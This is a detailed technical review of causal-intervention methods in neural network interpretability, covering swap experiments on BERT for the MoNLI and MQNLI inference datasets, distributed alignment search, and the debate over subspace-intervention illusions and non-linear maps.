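A tiny network from the same paper shows how this differs from ordinary accuracy. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units compute $0.45a + 0.05b$ and $0.05a + 0.5b$, and it returns "true" if their sum is above 1. It gets all four possible inputs right.

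The proposed algorithm stores $a$ in the first unit and $b$ in the second. If the base is (0, 1) and we copy the first unit's value from (1, 0), the algorithm has two 1s and returns "true", but the network's units sum to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it returns "false". The two disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%.

For comparison, a network that always returned "false" would score 75%, because only eight of the 32 swaps should produce "true". Eight swaps should change the tested network's answer, and it gets four of them right. Interchange intervention accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline like this or a separate score for the swaps that should change the answer.

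### Word meaning and negation in MoNLI

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) was the first paper to test BERT this way. It introduced a dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), of 2,678 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one noun, and one of the two nouns is a more general term (a hypernym) for the other (its hyponym). In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun is in the scope of "not", which reverses the direction of the inference. Half the pairs are labelled "entailment" and half "neutral".

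An algorithm with two steps solves the whole dataset. It first finds the relation between the two nouns, then reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not":

| Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis noun is | "Not"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding flowers / holding plants | More general | No | Entailment |
| holding plants / holding flowers | More specific | No | Neutral |
| not holding plants / not holding flowers | More specific | Yes | Entailment |
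| not holding flowers / not holding plants | More general | Yes | Neutral |

BERT did not initially perform the second step. After training on SNLI, a general inference dataset, it correctly classified 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. It treated negated sentences as if "not" were absent. Geiger and colleagues then trained it on some of the negated pairs, and it reached 90.0% accuracy on negated pairs whose nouns it had not seen in that further training. This suggests it had learned a general rule, but they considered the evidence weak because success on new examples does not guarantee any particular internal structure.

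The algorithm has one internal variable, the relation between the nouns. The 36 candidate sites for this variable in BERT are the vectors at [CLS], the premise noun and the hypothesis noun after each of the 12 layers.

### One swap, step by step

The paper illustrates the method with the word pairs trees/elms and pugs/dogs. The example below puts those words in sentences invented for this report and swaps the token vectors at the hypothesis noun after layer 3.

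The base example has the premise "The man is not near trees" and the hypothesis "The man is not near elms". "Elms" is more specific than "trees", and "not" reverses the relation, so the label is "entailment". The source example has the premise "She is walking pugs" and the hypothesis "She is walking dogs", where the hypothesis noun is more general.

The experimenter replaces the layer-3 vector at "elms" in the base with the one at "dogs". In the algorithm, the same swap changes the relation from "more specific" to "more general". The base still contains "not", so the algorithm now returns "neutral". The swap succeeds if BERT also returns "neutral".

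However, BERT might return "neutral" simply because the layer-3 vector mostly identifies the word. The later layers would then compare "trees" with "dogs", and neither entails the other. A source with "dogs" in the premise and "pugs" in the hypothesis can distinguish the two explanations. Its relation is the same as the base's, so the output should stay the same if BERT implements the algorithm, but should switch to "neutral" if BERT compares "trees" with "pugs". A test that requires every swap within a varied set of examples to succeed includes many cases like this.

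### Finding subsets on which every swap succeeds

Running every ordered pair at one site takes 2,678², or about 7 million, swaps. Doing this at all 36 sites would have taken more than 250 million swaps, which was too much computation. Geiger and colleagues instead ran a random selection of swaps at each site, then ran all 7 million only at the site with the most promising results, the hypothesis noun after layer 3.

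They treated the results as a graph in which each example is a node and a link joins two examples if swaps between them match the algorithm in both directions. A clique is a set of examples in which every pair is linked, so BERT and the algorithm respond identically to every swap within it.

No fast method for finding the largest clique is known, so they used a greedy search. It starts with all the examples and removes those with the fewest links in which the swap changed BERT's output, down to a minimum number (they tried values from 1 to 10). It then repeatedly removes the example with the fewest links of any kind until all the remaining examples are linked to each other.

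The search found four separate cliques, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest is 3.7% of MoNLI, and the four together are 9.1%.

To judge whether chance could explain them, Geiger and colleagues considered a graph of $n$ = 2,678 nodes in which each possible link exists with a probability of one half. The expected number of cliques with $k$ members is

$$\binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

For any $k$ above 20, this is less than $10^{-8}$. For 98 it is around $10^{-1250}$.

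Real links aren't independent, though. Many MoNLI examples share nouns, so they probably respond alike to a swap, and the clique of 98 contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct hyponyms. As a rough correction, we can count all examples that share a hyponym as one. The expected number of 13-member cliques among 69 nodes is then still only about $10^{-10}$, so scrambled outputs remain a very poor explanation.

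### What a match on under 4% of the data shows

A site that BERT ignores is a more serious alternative explanation for a clique than random output. Each of the two word relations appears in half of the examples, and a swap between two examples with the same relation should leave the output unchanged. An ignored site would pass every such test, because swaps there never affect the output. If BERT classified all the examples correctly, 1,339 of them would form a clique even if the site held no useful information.

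Geiger and colleagues therefore counted only cliques that contain both relations. Within such a clique, a swap between examples with different relations must reverse BERT's answer in both directions. This requirement is more demanding when the relations are evenly mixed, because a clique with 49 examples of each has 2,401 such pairs, while a clique of 97 and 1 has only 97. They report that each of their four cliques had many pairs in which a swap changed the output, so the result can't be explained by BERT ignoring the swapped site.

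The scoring is also very strict, so 3.7% understates how often swaps succeeded. Suppose that 99% of all swaps matched the algorithm and the failures were scattered at random. The largest set of MoNLI examples without a single failure would then have only about 300 members, 11% of the data. Geiger and colleagues add further reasons to treat their figures as a minimum. They searched one site fully, assumed that BERT stores the relation in the same place for every example, swapped whole vectors when part of one might have worked better, and used a search that can miss larger cliques. (Later work on MoNLI swaps learned subspaces, which the next section covers.)

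It is less certain that the site holds the relation between the nouns. BERT could succeed on a limited set of MoNLI words by storing something simpler, such as whether the hypothesis noun names a broad category. "Dogs" would count as broad and "elms" as narrow, whatever the premise was. Words that play both roles would distinguish these possibilities, since "dogs" is more general than "pugs" but more specific than "animals". The largest clique has 13 hyponyms, so there may be few such words to test.

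The study therefore gives good evidence that, for some words, BERT's layer-3 vector at the hypothesis noun carries information that works like the algorithm's variable. It doesn't show that BERT uses this algorithm for MoNLI in general, so the "partially" in the paper's title is fair.

### Longer sentences: MQNLI

The second study, from 2021, used a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Its sentences come from a template with two quantifiers ("every", "some", "no" or "not every") and optional negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Padding tokens replace any missing optional words, so every word lines up with its counterpart in the other sentence and in all other examples.

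The labels come from a tree-shaped algorithm based on natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with sentences instead of translating them into formulas. The algorithm finds the relation between each pair of corresponding words, combines these into relations between phrases, and finally into the relation between the two sentences.

On the hardest split of the data, BERT scored 88.5% on the test set, but only about 49% without pretraining. A network built specially around the tree scored 80.2%. A BiLSTM, an older recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, scored 46.3%, although it reached 99.4% on its training data.

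Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT succeeds because it computes the same intermediate relations as the tree. They tested each relation separately. For example, to test the relation between the object noun phrases, they used a high-level model with a single internal variable that combines the two objects' nouns and adjectives. All the other words feed directly into the output.

In a shortened example, the base contains "some happy baker" and "no baker", which contradict each other because happy bakers are bakers. Suppose the source has "happy person" in the premise and "happy baker" in the hypothesis, so the premise's phrase is more general. When that relation is put into the base, the predicted answer becomes "neutral", because there could be a happy person whether or not there are any bakers.

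For each variable, they tried dozens of sites. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs at each site, and looked for the largest clique. A clique counted only if the swap changed the algorithm's output for at least one pair in it.

The best result was for the object noun phrases, where BERT matched the algorithm on 38.3% of the 1,000 examples at layer 4 above the premise's object adjective. Negation came next with 21.4%, and the other 11 variables in the main results scored between 5.5% and 14.1%. The BiLSTM never scored above 2.5%, and it scored 0.7% for the object noun phrases.

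Requiring only one impactful pair per clique is a weak criterion. A clique of 383 examples has 73,153 pairs, and it would qualify even if almost every swap should leave the output unchanged. The BiLSTM's tiny scores suggest that large cliques don't arise automatically, but the BiLSTM fails the task, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The share of impactful pairs in each clique would be more informative.

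Besides full sentences, BERT's training data included pairs of phrases labeled with intermediate relations, such as the relation between two noun phrases. Without these phrase pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The swaps show that BERT uses something like the noun-phrase relation when it processes whole sentences, but it did not learn that relation from sentence labels alone.

### Testing neighbouring algorithms

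Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 variants of the noun-phrase model, removing one or two of the four words that feed the variable or adding another word. None scored higher than the original:

| Words that feed the variable | Largest clique |
|---|---|
| Both object nouns and both object adjectives | 38.3% |
| The same four plus the premise's subject noun | 37.2% |
| The same four plus the premise's verb | 35.6% |
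| All but the premise's noun | 33.8% |
| The hypothesis's noun and adjective only | 32.1% |
| All but the hypothesis's noun | 31.9% |
| All but the premise's adjective | 15.8% |
| All but the hypothesis's adjective | 15.7% |
| The two nouns only | 8.8% |

This strengthens the study, because a high-level model is more convincing when similar ones do worse. But some of the differences are small. With the premise's subject noun added, the model fits 11 fewer examples in 1,000, and the paper gives no margin of error. A variable with no access to the premise's noun phrase also still fits 321 examples, which is odd because a relation needs both sides. Perhaps many of the examples in these cliques don't depend on the relation. The table is stronger evidence that the site carries information about the object noun phrases than of exactly how BERT combines the four words.

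In the first preprint, Geiger and colleagues wrote that BERT realizes the "approximate causal structure" of the tree. In the published version, which added the comparison with neighbouring models, they claim only that it realizes "parts" of that structure. The later wording fits the results better because the experiments don't show BERT computing several of the tree's relations on the same examples. Each variable had its own high-level model and its own clique.

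Both studies also ran probes. On MQNLI, probes detected the noun-phrase relation nearly everywhere, but swaps located it in only a few places, as the first section described. On MoNLI, probes could read the relation between the nouns at 34 of the 36 sites. The two exceptions were the [CLS] vectors output by the first two layers. Two of the 34 sites, the last-layer vectors at the nouns, cannot affect the classifier.

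### Choosing the examples after the swaps

Both studies selected their cliques because the swaps within them had succeeded, so a perfect score on those examples is guaranteed and doesn't predict the result on a new example. The chance calculation for MoNLI partly addresses this problem, since cliques of that size are unlikely to arise from random results, but it doesn't provide a rule for which sentences the algorithm describes.

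Reporting accuracy over all pairs avoids the selection, but the score is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that an algorithm scoring 70% might be mostly right or might be a completely misleading account of the network. They also call the clique score too rigid, because one failed swap is enough to exclude an example.

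To test the earlier toy example on a real model, they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, they could find the three numbers stored separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, every partial sum fitted the model some of the time, but none fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because a decoder processing the second number has access to the first but not the third.

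Pîslar and colleagues address this by letting different inputs follow different algorithms. A combined model might have the network add $x$ and $y$ first for some inputs and $y$ and $z$ first for others. They assign the remaining inputs to a trivial model, which is always accurate because it specifies only that the network returns the right sum, not the steps in between. They call the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model the strength of the hypothesis, and report it alongside accuracy.

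In a second task with 64 logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs without a failed swap. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because a combination has more ways to fit. The search also assigns inputs to algorithms based on their swap results, so the selection problem remains.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) deal with it more directly in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They look for a set of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs match in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the set. If swaps also succeed on the inputs the classifier picks, the set reflects a real boundary in how the network behaves.

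One test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a decoder, to answer questions about a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Swaps produced the predicted answer in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. Almost all the successes involved the first three statements or the last one. When a rule based on those positions selected new inputs, swap accuracy on them was 90%, compared with 98% when a classifier selected inputs using the model's internal features.

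The same paper shows that an algorithm can match a model almost perfectly on a large set of inputs even when the algorithm's variable is misnamed. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" and deliberately began with the wrong hypothesis that a site in layer 7 holds the final answer. Its swap accuracy was 78%. The swaps worked mainly on inputs where "$p$ and $q$" is false, so that the answer is $r$. The site held only $r$. If each of the three variables is true half the time, such a site should score 81% under the wrong hypothesis, which is close to what they found.

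The worry about broad and narrow nouns in MoNLI is the same, and a classifier could help there too. If the clique of 98 depends on its 13 hyponyms, swaps should also succeed in new sentences with those words, and failed swaps with other words might show what the site actually stores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method starts from an existing hypothesis and that they tried it mostly on algorithms with one variable. Their experiments, like those of Pîslar and colleagues, used only decoders.

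### More than one algorithm for the same network

Even a perfect score on all inputs might not identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true.

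Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms and searched all groups of neurons for the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each at several different sets of sites, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. A thousand MQNLI examples are a much stricter test, and the 22 neighbouring models all did worse on it. But those models were small variations on one idea. Nobody has listed all the plausible algorithms for MQNLI, and a very different one could fit as well or better. Li and colleagues conclude from their logic experiment that GPT-2 computes "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" and not the equivalent "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)", because they found a site for "$p$ and $q$". That site alone doesn't rule out another one for "$p$ or $r$", the kind of situation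 Méloux and colleagues found.

This problem is worse when researchers can choose how a variable relates to its site. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if researchers may apply any non-linear function to the activations before swapping, some match between network and algorithm always exists. Its experiments find such matches even in networks that can't solve the task. This objection doesn't apply to the two BERT studies, because they swapped the vectors without transforming them.

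How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Those who want to know how the network actually works need further criteria. For BERT, a modest claim such as "the layer-4 vector at this adjective carries information about the object noun phrases, and the output depends on it" still holds even if other algorithms also fit, but it does not imply that BERT reasons by natural logic.

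### Training a network to pass the test

Since a swap's outcome depends smoothly on the weights, researchers can also train a network to match an algorithm. Interchange intervention training teaches the network to give the same output after a swap as the algorithm gives after the same swap. A single update raised the swap accuracy of the tiny network with two inputs from 81.25% to 100% without changing its ordinary answers. With BERT on MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues reached nearly 100% on both ordinary and swap accuracy when they matched a phrase relation to a site in layer 6 or later. Training on extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences gave perfect ordinary accuracy but very low swap accuracy, so a BERT model can solve MQNLI without following the proposed algorithm at the chosen site. The high-level model can also be another network. In causal distillation, a smaller model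 learns to respond to swaps as a larger one does, and researchers at the Stanford AI Lab report that this improved on standard distillation in word prediction, the GLUE language benchmark and named-entity recognition. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, use a similar objective to train a language model that explains the decisions of classifiers for images and text.

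## Swapping subspaces instead of neurons or whole vectors

The MoNLI and MQNLI experiments swapped whole token vectors, which carry everything BERT encodes at a position. Replacing the vector at "elms" with the one at "dogs" changes the relation to the premise noun, but it also changes the word, its topic and anything else stored there. Swapping single neurons instead moves only a small part of a variable at a time if BERT spreads it over several hundred neurons, and those neurons probably carry other information too.

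Swapping a subspace can avoid both problems if the experimenter finds the right directions. Finding them is most of the work, and researchers disagree mainly about what a successful swap proves.

### Swapping only part of a vector

Let $h_b$ be the token vector from the base input and $h_s$ the one from the source. Let the columns of $Q$ be $k$ directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The swap is

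$$h' = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Multiplying by $QQ^{\top}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. The new vector therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. If $k$ is 768 in BERT-base, this is a whole-vector swap, and if each direction is a single neuron, it is a neuron swap. For one direction $v$, the formula becomes

$$h' = h_b + (v^{\top}h_s - v^{\top}h_b)\,v$$

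As an invented example, suppose two neurons encode grammatical number along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the identity of the noun along the perpendicular direction, $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The base vector $(-7, -1)$ has a number coordinate of $0.6 \times (-7) + 0.8 \times (-1) = -5$, which stands for singular. The source vector $(-5, 10)$ has a number coordinate of 5, which stands for plural.

| Swapped | Resulting vector | Number coordinate | Identity coordinate |
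|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−7, −1) | −5 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (−5, −1) | −3.8 | 3.4 |
| Neuron 2 | (−7, 10) | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| Both neurons | (−5, 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Direction $v$ | (−1, 7) | 5 | 5 |

Only the last swap changes the grammatical number without changing the noun. Swapping neuron 2 moves the number most of the way to plural, but it also changes the identity coordinate to 11.6, a value that neither sentence produced.

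### Directions from a linear classifier

One way to find directions is to train a linear probe. The weight vector of a probe that separates singular from plural subjects points from one group towards the other. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) trained eight such classifiers one after another, each at right angles to the earlier ones, using nullspace projection (explained in the next section). They call their method AlterRep.

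They used it to study sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". Here [MASK] lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT relies on an encoding of where the clause ends, changing that encoding so that [MASK] appears to be inside the clause should make a plural verb more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues changed only the vector at [MASK], in one layer at a time. They had trained the classifiers on past-tense sentences, whose verbs don't show number, so that the directions would be unlikely to encode agreement.

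In BERT-base, the change had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. The probability of the wrong verb, counting only "is" and "are", was 8% before the change, and the largest increase was 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Pushing the encoding the other way, towards "outside the clause", lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. Among sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the largest reduction was 16 points.

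As expected, the changes had no significant effect in control sentences where both nouns had the same number or there was no relative clause, and random eight-dimensional subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, so this is another case where BERT encodes information in places where it doesn't use it.

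Even in layer 7, BERT usually predicted the right verb. The eight directions may capture only part of the encoding, or BERT may identify the subject partly by other means. Changing only [MASK] also leaves the information at the other words intact.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much stronger effect by changing the subject's number directly. They trained their classifiers on the vectors of singular and plural subjects, again found eight directions, and reversed BERT's coordinates along them. Before the change, BERT-base chose the right form of "be" in 91.7% of their test sentences. After they changed the vectors at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. When they changed only the subject's vector in that layer, it still chose the right form in 57.5%.

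The effect of changing the subject's vector depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and changing its vector in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Changing the vector for "author" had no effect in this sentence, either alone or together with the vector for "admires".

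That is hard to reconcile with Michael Hanna and colleagues' finding that BERT uses number only at the subject and at words that agree with it. One possible explanation is that directions learned from subjects miss part of how BERT encodes number at an embedded verb.

The same problem appeared in layers 10 to 12, where the directions learned from subjects had no effect at any position. When Hao and Linzen trained new classifiers on vectors from the main verb's position and changed [MASK] in layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the classifier was trained on vectors from the wrong word. Their main results held in 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

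Neither study performed a true swap, because neither took a value from a source sentence. In their main settings, both reversed a coordinate's sign and made it four times as large, so 2 became −8. AlterRep also enlarged coordinates that already had the desired sign. Real plural sentences may never produce such values. The experiments show that these directions can control the verb, but copying the coordinates from a real sentence could have a smaller effect.

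Like any probe, these classifiers may pick out directions that the network doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes decoded the distance between brackets from small transformers. Deleting a few of the directions the probes found barely changed the models' accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it substantially.

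### Learning the directions from the swaps themselves

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, instead choose directions by whether swapping them has the right effect. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a high-level model, as the tests on MoNLI and MQNLI did, and looks for the subspace that behaves like one of that model's variables.

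They illustrate the idea with a network that takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it returns "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It gets every input right. Suppose the hypothesis is that neuron 1 holds $p$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm returns "true" after the swap. But the network's neurons become 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so it returns "false".

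The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly. Swapping the first coordinate and then rotating forward gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network returns "true". The algorithm describes the network perfectly, but only in these rotated coordinates, each of which combines both neurons.

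Nobody knows the right rotation for BERT in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a site, a variable $V$ and a number of dimensions $k$. Start with some rotation matrix $R$.
2. Take a base $b$ and a source $s$, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ after a swap of $V$.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each vector at the site by $R$. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source's, rotate back, and let the later layers run.
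4. Adjust $R$ to make the correct output more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

The training objective is to minimize

$$-\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $p_R$ is the probability the network gives to that output after the swap. Only $R$ changes during the search, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The method can also test several variables at once by giving each its own block of coordinates and its own source input.

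Because $R$ is learned, it can overfit. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space means setting 256 × 512, or 131,072, independent parameters. Interchange intervention accuracy should therefore be measured on pairs not used in the search for $R$, preferably with new words as well as new combinations of old ones.

### Word relations in BERT's [CLS] vector

For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT-base model that had already been through fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. They trained it further until it classified every MoNLI example correctly, including held-out ones. A rotation matrix covering all the tokens would have been too large, so they searched only the [CLS] vector, in layers 7, 9 and 11. These are the accuracies with 256 dimensions per variable:

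| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Nearest neuron-aligned swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and the relation between the nouns | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| The relation only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| The identity of one noun | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In layer 9, the model's output matched the algorithm's after every swap, whether the swap replaced negation, the relation or both. A whole-vector swap could not have separated the two variables, because it replaces them together.

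The last column comes from rounding each learned direction to a single neuron. These swaps did about as well as guessing between the two possible labels. But the neurons nearest to the learned directions aren't necessarily the best ones, so another set might do better. Geiger and colleagues also report a wider search over blocks of neurons, with accuracies from 0.50 to 0.64. All nine accuracies are identical to those for an unrelated task in the same paper, which suggests a copying error.

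The perfect scores also need some caution. The appendix describes separate evaluation sets of 1,000 to 1,920 examples, but the caption of the results table describes the accuracies as measured on training data. Each figure is also the best of three runs. Overfitting seems less likely to explain everything when the relation reaches 1.00 with only 64 dimensions, but that subspace still has 45,056 trainable parameters, compared with 10,000 training examples.

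These accuracies can't be compared directly with the clique sizes in the 2020 study, which also swapped a different token.

In a further experiment, Geiger and colleagues kept the 256 dimensions for the relation fixed and searched inside them for a smaller subspace that held the identity of one noun. They found one in layer 9 with an accuracy of 0.98. They conclude that the larger subspace, despite its perfect score, is a "data structure" that holds the two words, not an encoding of the relation between them.

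So the algorithm predicted every swap even though its variable had the wrong name. If a subspace holds both nouns, swapping it also swaps their relation, and the later layers can work out the answer from the words. The 2020 study left open whether BERT had stored the relation or something simpler. This result shows that swaps between complete noun pairs can't settle that question, though exchanging one noun at a time can.

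The same check gave the opposite result for a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). DAS found a subspace for "the first two objects are equal" with an accuracy of up to 0.99. When the researchers searched one such subspace for the identity of the first object, accuracy was only about 0.5, no better than chance. That network does seem to compute the relation without keeping the objects' identities.

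### How a swap can open a dormant pathway

Even a subspace that transfers to new examples may not be one that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

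Only the third unit carries the input's effect to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Now leave the third unit alone and look only at the first two. On a base of $x = 1$ they hold (1, 0), and on a source of $x = 5$ they hold (5, 0). The diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has a coordinate of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on the base and $5/\sqrt{2}$ on the source. Swapping along it adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2)$ to the base:

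| Swapped | First two units | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |

The last swap produces exactly the source's output for every pair of inputs, so DAS would give the diagonal a perfect score. But swapping both units completely doesn't change the output. Swapping along the diagonal takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes half of it into the dormant one, which no ordinary input activates.

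This is possible in real transformers. Each feed-forward network in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units and outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. The feed-forward networks in BERT-base are the same size.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's name-completion task, in which later heads use the order of the two names to determine which one to copy. They used DAS to find two directions for this order, one in the hidden units of the layer-8 feed-forward network and one in the residual stream after that layer. They then tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that the average preference has switched to the other name.

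| Swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

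For the feed-forward direction, most of the effect disappeared without the part that cannot affect the output by itself, and swapping all the hidden units had a slightly negative effect. This is the pattern in the toy network. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers removed the part that the main name-copying heads don't read.)

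They also found an effective direction after replacing the feed-forward network's weights with random ones. This is probably their best evidence that the direction reveals little about what the layer has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier update to the same token can bypass the swap. They also recommend checking how other components write to and read from any direction that DAS finds.

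### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information. The natural differences between two inputs usually include a part that later components don't use, so a genuine representation may include such a part too.

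They support this by applying the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. After they remove the unit's disconnected part, swapping the rest changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test apparently rejects a correct explanation.

This depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction. That length is less than 1, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it, although the formula for swapping along a direction requires a length of exactly 1. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, swapping along it gives the full output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the diagonal also passes, because the toy network's single output depends on only one direction in the space of its three hidden units. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show whether the removal test works.

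The argument about GPT-2 is more informative. Wu and colleagues consider the search a failure because the direction it found changes only 4.2% of answers in a model that is right 91.6% of the time. They point out that a logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component matters if intervening on it reliably halves the logit difference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer.

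In a second experiment, on facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, Makelov and colleagues did find directions that often changed the answer and stopped working without their disconnected part. But they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce the source's answer, and they would not expect it to work for other facts.

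Neither main experiment shows a dormant pathway that changes most answers on new examples. The two groups also largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward units. High accuracy on new examples protects against many false findings in practice, but the toy network shows that it can't rule out a dormant pathway in principle.

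The MoNLI result looks less vulnerable than a search inside a feed-forward network, because Geiger and colleagues swapped part of the [CLS] vector that BERT passes between layers. But information from the nouns can still bypass the swapped vector and reach [CLS] through attention in layers 10 to 12. Swapping the whole [CLS] vector in layer 9 would be a simple check. If BERT then kept its answer for the base input, the subspace's perfect score would be suspicious.

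### Why the map has to be restricted

DAS can only rotate a vector, which is a linear operation. Without that restriction, as Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, some map can match any algorithm for a task to any network. Their proof assumes five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
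- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy for a language model to meet. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supply an activation that produces that output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

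The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. But Sutter and colleagues came close to learning one when they trained non-linear maps on the Pythia models, using the name-completion task and a simple algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. In networks with random weights, the maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples. Testing on new examples is therefore not enough to justify a very flexible map.

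Flexible maps also erased differences between layers. In the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps worked well in the first layer of a small network and poorly in the third, while non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three, so comparing layers no longer helped locate the algorithm. But for an algorithm that copies the first object, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50%, probably because they were still too small.

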